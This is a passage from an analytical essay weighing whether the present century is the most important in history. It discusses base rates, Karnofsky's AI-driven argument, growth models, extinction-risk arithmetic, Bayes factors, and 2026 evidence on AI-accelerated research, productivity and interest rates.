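The way you combine estimates from different classes also matters. Suppose you can't decide between deBoer's 0.033% and Alexander's 30% for another industrial revolution. The ordinary average is 15%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1%. If you think each man has a 50% chance of having chosen the right class, the ordinary average is correct, because half the time you would face a 30% chance. The combined figure would fall to 1% only if you were about 97% sure that deBoer was right to count years.

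## The argument that AI makes this the most important century

A base rate leaves out whatever is special about the case at hand. The best-known attempt to say what is special about this century comes from Holden Karnofsky, who published it in 2021 as a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a funder whose researchers had written long reports on AI and economic growth. As Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* summarises it, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

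1. Advanced technology could produce a civilisation that fills the galaxy and stays stable for billions of years.
2. AI that automates research could bring this about far sooner than most people imagine.
3. People will probably build such AI this century.
4. So people alive this century may be able to shape everything that follows.

The first premise relies partly on "digital people", conscious people made of software who live in virtual environments. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky suggests that the designers of those environments could program them to reset whenever society began to change in an unwanted way, for example if a certain religion lost its dominance. Value lock-in could then last as long as the computers did.

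For the second premise, Karnofsky imagines an AI system that he calls PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It matters because it could restart a feedback loop that he thinks drove most of economic history. More resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. In his example, eight people have eight ideas, each of which raises the food supply by half. Food for eight becomes food for 205 (8 × 1.5⁸), and 205 people have 205 ideas. The loop stopped when people no longer had more children as they grew richer. But a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers can handle, so more resources could again lead to more minds producing ideas.

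Karnofsky based the third premise mainly on a method called biological anchors, which compares the computing power available for training AI with the amount that brains use. According to its projections, developers could afford to run as many computations by 2100 as all animals in history have performed. Writing more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he put the chance of transformative AI at over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

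He also gave odds for what would come next. If such AI arrives, Karnofsky sees at least a 50% chance that humans will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build the stable galactic civilisation. Taking these figures at their lowest:

2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

Karnofsky estimates a 15% to 30% chance that his main claim is true, counting both of these outcomes, so the two results are close to the ends of his range.

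### Two replies to "too wild"

Many people reject all this as too wild to take seriously. Karnofsky first replies that the alternatives are wild too. One alternative is that people will settle the galaxy, but not for another 500 or even 100,000 years. The universe is almost 14 billion years old, and he estimates that settling the whole galaxy would take about 1.4 billion more years at the speed of existing spacecraft. On a chart of that length, a delay of 100,000 years would be less than a pixel wide. People alive today would still be among the first of an enormous number of people, living on the planet that all the others came from.

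The other possibility is that nobody from Earth will ever settle the galaxy. Travel between the stars may be impossible, people may not want to go, or they may die out first. Karnofsky thinks this outcome is more likely than not. He doesn't think it is overwhelmingly likely, because that conclusion would require great confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over thousands of years. If astronomers found signs of intelligent life elsewhere, he would take his own view less seriously, since whatever had kept that life from spreading would probably stop us too.

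This is a good answer to anyone who thinks no generation could have a special place in history. It is much weaker support for singling out this century, because 100,000 years contain 1,000 centuries. Karnofsky accepts this, and puts the chance that a given century is the key one for launching a galactic civilisation at about 1 in 1,000. To raise that to between 15% and 30%, the rest of his evidence must have a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430.

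His second reply is about economic growth, which seems normal to us because it has continued all our lives. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, a little below the recent rate. After 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

He then takes a high estimate of the galaxy's mass, 4.5 trillion suns of 2 × 10³⁰ kg each, and divides it by the mass of a hydrogen atom:

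(4.5 × 10¹² × 2 × 10³⁰) / (1.67 × 10⁻²⁷) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms

The galaxy would therefore have to support about six of today's world economies for every atom in it. Other large galaxies are too far away to reach in that time, even at the speed of light. The table uses the same estimate of the number of atoms for other growth rates.

| Growth per year | Years until there is one of today's economies per atom |
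|---|---|
| 1% | 16,100 |
| 2% | 8,100 |
| 3% | 5,400 |
| 30% | 610 |
| 100% | 230 |

A mistake about the number of atoms would make little difference. With a million times as many, growth of 2% a year would reach the limit only about 700 years later. A similar calculation for energy, on the blog Do the Math, gives an earlier limit. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, people will need the sun's entire output in about 1,350 years, and the output of 100 billion stars about 1,100 years after that.

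Some readers objected that an economy can grow without using more matter, since people can keep finding better uses for the same atoms. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky answers with some very generous assumptions. Suppose the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person who had such seconds all year long. Growth of 2% would reach even that total in about 9,150 years. (He counts 3 × 10⁸ seconds in a year when there are 3 × 10⁷, but correcting this brings the date forward by little more than a century.)

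Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, explode or end in collapse, and that this century will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but a limit 80 centuries away is no reason to expect the change in this century rather than the fiftieth from now. Growth could also fade gradually without any decisive moment. To argue that the change will come sooner, he needs evidence that growth tends to speed up.

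### Acceleration, a jump or a slowdown

That evidence comes mostly from Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, put world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, or four million people living on $400 each. By 2019 it was $74 trillion. He fitted the figures in between with a model in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Without its random shocks, the model is:

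growth rate = s × (output)ᴮ

Here s and B are constants. If B is zero, the economy grows by the same percentage every year. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% and takes 68% as long as the one before.

Doublings that keep getting shorter in this way all fit into a finite time. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the next doubling took 68% as long, or 13 years, and later ones kept shrinking at the same rate, infinitely many doublings would take about 41 years in total, ending around 2060. Roodman's fitted model gives an earlier date, 2047, give or take 16 years, because it projects faster growth than the world has recently had.

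Infinite output is impossible, so the model must fail at some point, as a similar one already has. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population and projected, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then halved. According to a comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, models of early growth naturally end this way, and there is no deep puzzle in a curve that fitted the past and then stopped working.

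Roodman looked for such failures in his own model. He fitted it to the data up to a given date, simulated many possible futures, and checked where the next real figure fell among them. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the next two figures, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low. His smooth curve therefore missed both a jump in the 19th century and a recent slowdown.

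The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that there was a long acceleration. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined the sources of the ancient figures. The population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in a well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer seem to go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concluded that one transition around the time of the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as an acceleration over millennia.

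In a reply, one of his readers agreed that the ancient data are poor but thought throwing them out removes evidence on both sides. Growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the records get better. A model with separate jumps also has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit more closely even if it is wrong. Roodman added that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer thought, even though any value above zero eventually leads to infinity.

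Even if past growth came in separate jumps, another jump could follow. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a 2000 paper by Robin Hanson, who treated history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. He wrote that if the next transition resembled the earlier ones, the economy might start doubling every two weeks or less, perhaps within a century. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable best guess, but says there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern. The forecast relies on a pattern drawn from only two transitions, which is very weak evidence.

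The case for a slowdown is simpler because it rests on modern figures. Nielsen (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures*, finds that the growth of population and output followed an accelerating curve until about 1950, then shifted to a slower path. He also says that the industrial revolution had no effect on the curve, even in Britain, which is hard to reconcile with Roodman's results for the 19th century. One of Karnofsky's readers pointed out that the world economy was growing by about 6% a year in 1965, has doubled three times since, and now grows by about 3%. Earlier in history, three doublings had normally made growth faster. The reader suspects that growth rates have already peaked.

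*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers an explanation for both the long acceleration in growth and the steadier growth since. For most of history, extra output allowed people to raise more children, so labour, capital and technology could all build up together. Once richer families began having fewer children, labour stopped keeping pace. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years.

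If Davidson is right, growth will continue much as it is unless something restores the old feedback loop. The growth record then makes an AI-driven explosion easier to believe but doesn't show that one is coming. Karnofsky seems to agree. He told the same reader that, based only on current economic trends, he might put the chance of a growth explosion this century at 5 to 10%. The rest of his confidence comes from his views about AI.

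### Vague words and long chains

Critics complain that Karnofsky never says how to measure the importance of a century. Without a measure, nobody can compare centuries, so nobody can show he is wrong. MacAskill found the same problem in Parfit's work and had to supply a definition himself.

In *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of his Cold Takes series, Karnofsky distinguishes two meanings of the title. This could be the most important century for humanity because it is when humans stop being the main force in events and have their best chance to influence what comes next. It could also be the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, if values are locked in for good. If something like PASTA is developed this century, he gives the first at least a 50% chance and the second at least 25%.

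The first meaning is easier to defend than it sounds. Karnofsky accepts that an earlier century may have been the most important for chimpanzees, and that a later one may be the most important for whatever comes after us. He imagines someone in the Scientific Revolution saying they live in the most important millennium, and a digital person in 2080 saying they live in the most important decade, and says they could all be right. They could be if each is talking about the future of their own kind, but Parfit meant all of human history, including its future.

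He also writes that he chose the phrase mainly as a "wake-up call", and that if something more remarkable happened in five billion years, he would still think the series was right in general. This is reasonable if his aim is to get people to prepare for AI. But it means critics who refute the claim in the title are refuting something he only partly defends.

Another complaint is that the argument has many steps, each of which sounds plausible. The economist Philip Trammell imagines 1,000 people considering a ten-step argument of this kind, with one in ten of those remaining giving up at each step. About 349 people accept the conclusion and 651 do not. Yet nine in ten of the people who reached any given step accepted it, so the believers can truthfully tell each sceptic that most people who understood her objection rejected it.

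Trammell infers that widespread disbelief is evidence against the argument even when each disbeliever's reason looks weak. That seems right, but the strength of this evidence depends on why people rejected the argument. Their disbelief should count for a lot if they found a flaw, but it is little evidence that any step is false if they disliked where the argument was heading and rejected the next step they conveniently could.

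Karnofsky responds that he assigned probabilities to his main steps and multiplied them, so his estimate already allows for some of them to fail. The steps also allow for human control to end in several ways, whether through digital people, misaligned AI (AI with aims that conflict with ours) or something else. The result is still sensitive to small doubts. Someone who gives each of his three steps a probability of one-third, instead of one-half or two-thirds, gets 1 in 27, or about 4%.

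### Revolutions after this one

An AI revolution as large as the industrial one could take place this century without making it the most important. One reader asked Karnofsky how many more revolutions of that size might happen before a stable galactic civilisation exists. If there were ten, and nothing else distinguished them, the first would have a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest. The reader thought this could change the probability of Karnofsky's headline claim tenfold but make little difference to what anyone should do now. The reader would have preferred him to argue only that AI will be extremely important.

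Another participant replied that AI might speed up change so much that many of the later revolutions would fall in the same century. That century could then be the most important even if AI was not the most important invention. This is a good reply if growth explodes, but if growth rises only to 5% a year, most of those revolutions will come in later centuries.

The reader also suggested that earlier people may have had a better chance to influence AI, for example during the world wars, which helped decide which countries would lead in technology. Karnofsky replies that the effects of their actions on AI were too chaotic for anyone to predict. He thus distinguishes influence from importance, much as MacAskill does.

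Lock-in matters most to the argument because it would prevent a later century from undoing what happens in this one. Karnofsky lists it among the weak points of his series and admits he could have done more to explain how AI would cause it.

### How much the time of perils must assume

The philosopher David Thorstad has examined what people must believe about the future if they want to treat reducing extinction risk today as overwhelmingly valuable. *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model devised by Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the value v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

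v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20%, this comes to only four centuries' worth. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. They raise the chance of survival by fr. Surviving this century is worth v/r, counting the century itself and everything that may follow, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A higher risk makes survival harder to achieve but also makes the future shorter, and the two effects balance exactly.

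Thorstad thinks the best way to avoid this result is the time of perils view. His formula for that case can show how soon and how far the risk must fall. The table gives the value, in centuries of human existence, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in this century only.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
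| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, the value would be 0.1. Reducing risk now becomes hugely valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is close to zero. Karnofsky's first premise requires a lower risk than anything in the table. For a civilisation to have even a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, its risk of ending would have to average less than about 1 in 14 million per century.

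In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that no case for such a drop is strong enough unless it appeals to AI. People who appeal to AI usually say that an AI that shared human aims would deal with the other threats and help people settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. This might work, but it relies heavily on a technology they also consider the greatest danger.

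One reply to Thorstad is that the alternatives are strange too. The risk can't always have been 20% a century, since the chance of surviving 2,000 such centuries is about 1 in 10¹⁹⁴. If it is 20% now, it must have risen, so it may fall again. His argument also concerns the value of reducing risk, not whether this century is decisive. If the risk is 20% and stays there, this century has a one in five chance of being the last, which Parfit would have called decisive.

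### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who objected to using extinction estimates in policy, offer a rival view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They expect its effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to change how they work are separate stages, each with its own delays. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them.

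Their main disagreement with Karnofsky is therefore over his second premise. He could reply that research is a special case, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world also limits the speed of research, since developers have to learn from how people use their products, and experiments on people take time. Their argument seems more convincing for medicine than for mathematics or software.

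Later in 2025 they explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. They also wrote an article with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if developers built and deployed it soon. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and when anyone will build such AI, rather than what it would do.

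### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill has since changed his mind about how influential the present is. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a hundred years of technological progress into less than ten. Less has to be true for this claim to hold than for Karnofsky's.

The amount of thinking that humans put into research grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and his co-author, Fin Moorhouse, estimate that the cost of running an AI model at a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI "researchers" to grow 25-fold a year.

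Suppose that AI does one unit of research for every 100 that humans do. A year later, humans do 104 units and AI does 25. After another year, humans do 108 and AI does 625. AI can therefore go from doing about 1% of the research to doing most of it in two years, so a long period in which AI adds little to research is weak evidence that it will never add much.

The 25-fold rate has to last until AI systems can do what human researchers do, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the trends behind it to slow. They estimate that training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they meet limits such as the supply of electricity, and that better algorithms will make training another 1,000 times more efficient. Over ten years, these gains together would be a fivefold improvement each year, compared with at least tenfold recently. Progress also doesn't increase in proportion to research effort.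 They expect slower gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive, than in mathematics and computer science.

To show why speed would matter, they imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the United States drops the first atomic bomb three months after starting to develop it. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Elections and court cases would still take as long as they do now, while technology changed ten times faster.

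MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a decade to bring several "grand challenges", including new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the danger that whoever controls the most advanced AI will seize power. Some of the resulting decisions would be hard to reverse, but the claim doesn't need them to last for billions of years, so it doesn't require a galactic civilisation, permanent lock-in or a risk of extinction that falls almost to zero. It also involves no comparison with later centuries, so a bigger revolution in 2300 would not refute it.

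MacAskill and Moorhouse still rely on most of Karnofsky's second and third premises, that AI able to replace human researchers will be built fairly soon and that faster research will lead to faster technological change. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about delays is therefore at least as serious for them as for Karnofsky. If the same progress took 60 years instead of ten, Karnofsky could still be right about the century, but MacAskill and Moorhouse would be wrong about the speed, and governments would have much more time to adapt.

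## What evidence could outweigh the base rate

Any particular order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards has a chance of only about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet someone who watches the cards being dealt can be sure what order they came in. A claim can therefore be believable despite a tiny prior. But MacAskill thinks the claim to be among the most influential people ever is "fishy" as well as unlikely, and he compares it to a pack dealt in perfect order.

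A fair shuffle is as likely to leave a pack of cards in perfect order as in any other particular order, but perfect order could also mean that nobody shuffled the pack. Suppose the chance of that was only 1 in 1,000 beforehand, and that an unshuffled pack is in perfect order half the time. Anyone who sees perfect order should then think it more than 10⁶⁴ times likelier that nobody shuffled the pack than that somebody did. A jumbled order gives no such reason to doubt the shuffle, because an unshuffled pack would hardly ever be in that particular order.

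In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill adds that he would have no such reason for doubt if he concluded that his century was the 1,047th most influential. Several familiar mistakes could lead people to rank their own century first, but none leads them to rank it 1,047th.

A stranger rival explanation is that we live in a computer simulation. Our descendants might simulate the most influential period far more often than any other, just as historians study the industrial revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. People who seem to live in that period would then have more reason than others to suspect they are in a simulation, where trying to improve the long-run future might achieve little. MacAskill prefers more ordinary explanations, such as that some of the arguments are weaker than they look. That seems sensible, since people do make mistakes and nobody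 knows whether anyone will run such simulations.

### Where the limit of 100 comes from

MacAskill estimates that an ordinary era would look decisive about 1% of the time, so the Bayes factor for an era looking decisive is at most 100, or about 14 if one uses his own list of momentous periods instead. The factor can't be higher because he already assumes that people at the real hinge of history would be certain to see signs of it.

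Counting centuries could not have produced a much higher limit. Even if none of the past 100 centuries had shown convincing false signs of a turning point, Laplace's rule would still give the next ordinary century a 1 in 102 chance of showing them. A larger factor has to come from understanding how something works.

The limit also applies only to the vague observation that an era "looks decisive". Prophets who name a date for the end of the world and machines that do scientific research might both make a century look decisive, but they are very different evidence. No earlier century had such machines, so we can't use history to estimate how often they would appear in an ordinary century.

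The table combines three priors with three Bayes factors. The lowest prior is from MacAskill's 2019 post, and the other two are from Ord's counts of centuries and of lives. A barely significant randomised trial provides a Bayes factor of roughly 3, and the diplomats' labels in the study of American cables provided a factor of 43.

| Prior | Factor of 3 | Factor of 43 | Factor of 100 | Factor needed for 50% |
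|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.04% | 0.1% | 99,999 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.15% | 2.1% | 4.8% | 1,999 |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 69% | 84% | 19 |

The choice of prior matters more here than the evidence. Replacing the weakest evidence with the strongest multiplies the odds by 33, but replacing the lowest prior with the highest multiplies them by more than 5,000. Someone who starts at 1 in 20 and has only weak evidence ends up at 14%, compared with 4.8% for someone who starts at 1 in 2,000 and has the strongest evidence in the table. Two people could agree about every fact concerning AI and still end up at 0.1% and 84% because they started with different priors.

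### How strong ordinary evidence can be

In his 2021 essay "Strong evidence is common", Mark Xu argues that people meet very large Bayes factors every day. Before a stranger introduces himself, the odds that he is called Mark Xu are at best 1 to a million. Once he has said that this is his name, most people would bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows the same one. Hearing him say it therefore has a Bayes factor of about 20 million, which makes MacAskill's demand for a factor of 10,000 seem easier to meet.

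One of Xu's readers replied that he would be much more suspicious if a stranger claimed to be Lee Kuan Yew, the founding prime minister of Singapore. Both names are improbable, but people have more reason to falsely claim the second. This is MacAskill's point about fishiness. Saying that one lives at the hinge of history is more like claiming to be Lee Kuan Yew.

Another participant in the discussion, Marcello Herreshoff, pointed out that a rival explanation can limit how certain you can be. If one person in 1,000 carries a perfectly forged licence, looking at licences can never make you more than 99.9% sure of anyone's name. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose you think AI is ten times more likely to bring a large but ordinary technological revolution than the most important event in history. If both would look the same until 2030, nothing you see before then, however dramatic, can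 raise the probability of the second above 1 in 11. To raise it further, you would need evidence that is more likely under the second possibility than under the first.

Several pieces of evidence may also count for little more than one if they share a source. Ten independent observations that each triple the odds would together multiply them by 59,049 (3¹⁰), but ten newspaper articles based on one press release might only triple them. Company leaders' statements, excited news coverage and rising share prices often have the same cause, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence.

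### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky gave a different argument against very low priors in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A stranger in an alley asks you for five dollars and promises to use magical powers to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). You follow a rule, based on a suggestion by Robin Hanson, that the chance of being able to decide the fate of a given number of people shrinks in proportion to that number, so you put the chance that he can do it at one in a googolplex. Even when the stranger tears open the sky, you refuse, because no human being could take in enough evidence to overcome a prior that low.

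In a story by Yudkowsky, a physicist shows you simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. You reject them because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants, and you can't believe that people alive now could affect so many. The story shows that a rule meant to keep people modest can make them reject good physics.

The figures for our own future are much less extreme. Yudkowsky supposes that it could contain about 10⁸⁰ lives of a century each, and that the first 100 billion people determine whether those lives happen. By Hanson's rule, the prior for being one of those people is around 10⁻⁶⁸, close to the probability of guessing the order of a shuffled pack of cards. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. A person's eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, and seeing that you live on Earth before anyone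 has settled the galaxy provides enough evidence.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a prior of one in a million trillion settles the matter. But looking around shows only that you live early. It doesn't show that early people decide what happens later, which Yudkowsky assumes, or that this century matters more than the next five.

Yudkowsky also warns against treating yourself as one of a large group of deluded people who think they are important. If you did, every argument you made in your defence would count as more delusion, and you could never find out that you were right. MacAskill's suspicion of his own reasoning need not go that far, because a person can look for evidence that others can check. If strong evidence appears for something you thought almost impossible, Yudkowsky recommends asking whether your prior was too low.

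Economic growth is one example of strong evidence that anyone can check. MacAskill considers it the best argument that the present is unusually influential, because growth at anything like today's rate can't last 10,000 years. He reasons that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. That is 0.1% per century if divided equally among the 100 centuries. Growth figures can therefore provide most of the evidence needed to narrow billions of years down to a hundred centuries, but they don't show which of those centuries is the most influential.

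### Evidence that earlier false alarms also had

Public excitement is very weak evidence that AI will be decisive, because people were also excited about the first Atlantic telegraph cable and cold fusion. Insiders' testimony is stronger evidence when they know things that outsiders don't, but López de Gómara and the First Emperor's ministers were insiders too. MacAskill's 2019 post lists technologies that people thought were more dangerous than they were, including bicycles, trains and nuclear power. He calls the list anecdotal and wishes someone would count how often people overreact and how often they underreact.

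Investment booms are harder to judge. British investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s, as Americans did on internet companies after 2000, but both technologies turned out to be important. A boom may be reasonable evidence that a technology will be useful, but it is much weaker evidence that the technology will change the world as much as farming did, since the internet had a boom and hasn't done that.

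The revenue of AI companies is better evidence than their share prices, because it comes from customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Growth that fast can't last long in an ordinary economy, because revenue starting at $50 billion a year would exceed the size of the world economy in less than four years. Either growth will slow soon or revenue will become very strong evidence of an economic explosion, and the figures so far are consistent with both.

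In his chapter, MacAskill complained that the arguments that the present is decisive did not rest on data, extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms, and that few outside critics had examined them. By these standards, arguments about the speed of AI are now much stronger than they were in 2020, while arguments about permanent value lock-in have improved less.

### Faster research at Anthropic

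The feedback loop in Karnofsky's argument requires AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks looking for this effect at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers studied internal results for released and unreleased models, surveyed staff and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that extra computing power did not explain this, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

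The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of this evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, according to METR. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, though they are relying on an evaluator as well as the company.

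A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working much faster than that. Better AI comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, the speed-up in researchers' work is the square of the speed-up in methods:

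2² = 4, and 3² = 9

Cotra raises this to about ten, because each new method is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. She stresses how uncertain this is. The two figures may be close by chance, since people are often bad at judging how much a tool helps them.

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar conclusion about self-improving AI and notes that METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead. But one measured doubling is a very short trend, and even von Foerster's population curve, which fitted centuries of data, failed.

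A finding that AI lets researchers improve AI twice as fast would be evidence of a kind that no earlier false alarm quite had. The telegraph, for example, did not let people invent better telegraphs twice as fast. If such a finding is five times likelier when AI is about to transform the economy than when it is not, it would raise a 15% probability of that transformation to 47%. The factor of five is a guess, and the finding is much weaker evidence about whether the change would be the most important ever.

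### What AI still can't do alone

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group chose a recent technique by human researchers, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to find something equally good. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

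METR and Epoch may both be right. AI can make a researcher much faster by writing code and running experiments while a person still supplies the best ideas. But if the research loop still needs people at one stage, the number of people limits its speed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold annual growth in AI researchers would not produce 25-fold growth in research. So Epoch's result is evidence against an explosion in the very near future. It covers only one technique, though, and a person asked to match a particular discovery might also fail.

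Epoch also gave AI systems work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt, which used tasks that an Epoch researcher took from his own job. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that newer models still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

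In mathematics, by contrast, OpenAI released AI solutions on 24 November 2026 to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in a blog post that month, called the two big open problems in optimisation. One disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest route between corners of many-dimensional shapes. According to GeekRadar's article "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere", an internal OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December.

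A computer program called Lean verified the Hirsch proof and the main result about the Poincaré conjecture, so these results, unlike cold fusion, have survived checking. They are strong evidence that AI can produce original ideas, at least where it can test them without physical experiments. They don't show how quickly AI could develop a drug or rebuild a factory, which depends on slower experiments and on people's willingness to change.

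### Productivity and interest rates

An economic revolution should eventually raise productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had grown 2.1% over the past year, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Growth was faster during the internet boom, and this figure alone does not suggest a new industrial revolution.

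Slow productivity growth is decent evidence that AI had not transformed the economy by 2026, but weak evidence about what it will do by 2040. Nobody looking at British income around 1800 would have suspected that an industrial revolution was under way. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic effects lag behind its test scores because test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and companies sometimes train their systems for the tests.

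Interest rates might give an earlier warning, because they depend on what people expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in their 2023 essay "AGI and the EMH". Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. In both cases people would save less and borrow more, so lenders could charge higher rates. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation, r, is:

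r = ρ + γg

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth rate of spending, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Even a 10% expected chance of 30% growth in the coming year would raise the rate by about 2.5 percentage points. A yearly risk of extinction would also raise it. Long-term rates after inflation were below 2% when the essay came out, so Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether good or bad, within the next few decades.

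In their 2025 paper "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?", Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields usually fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model, this means investors either expected less growth than before or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or enormous abundance, had become less likely.

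These studies are evidence against an imminent explosion, because investors lose money when they are wrong. But investors in London barely anticipated war in July 1914, and it is hard to profit from predicting the end of the world. Both studies also cover a period before the acceleration that METR measured. A rise of several percentage points in long-term interest rates, without higher government borrowing or another ordinary cause, would be much more informative than the calm of 2023.

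### Why MacAskill changed his mind

In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had previously relied on what he calls the outside view, assuming that long-run trends would continue and doubting that any particular time was special. Taking the inside view means reasoning from how a process works. In early 2020, for example, people who understood exponential growth could see that a few coronavirus cases would soon disrupt the whole world, although nothing similar had happened in their lifetimes.

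MacAskill had been informally comparing the two approaches since he wrote his sceptical article. He thought the inside view had done better on the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. Some people who reasoned this way had also made a lot of money betting on their predictions.

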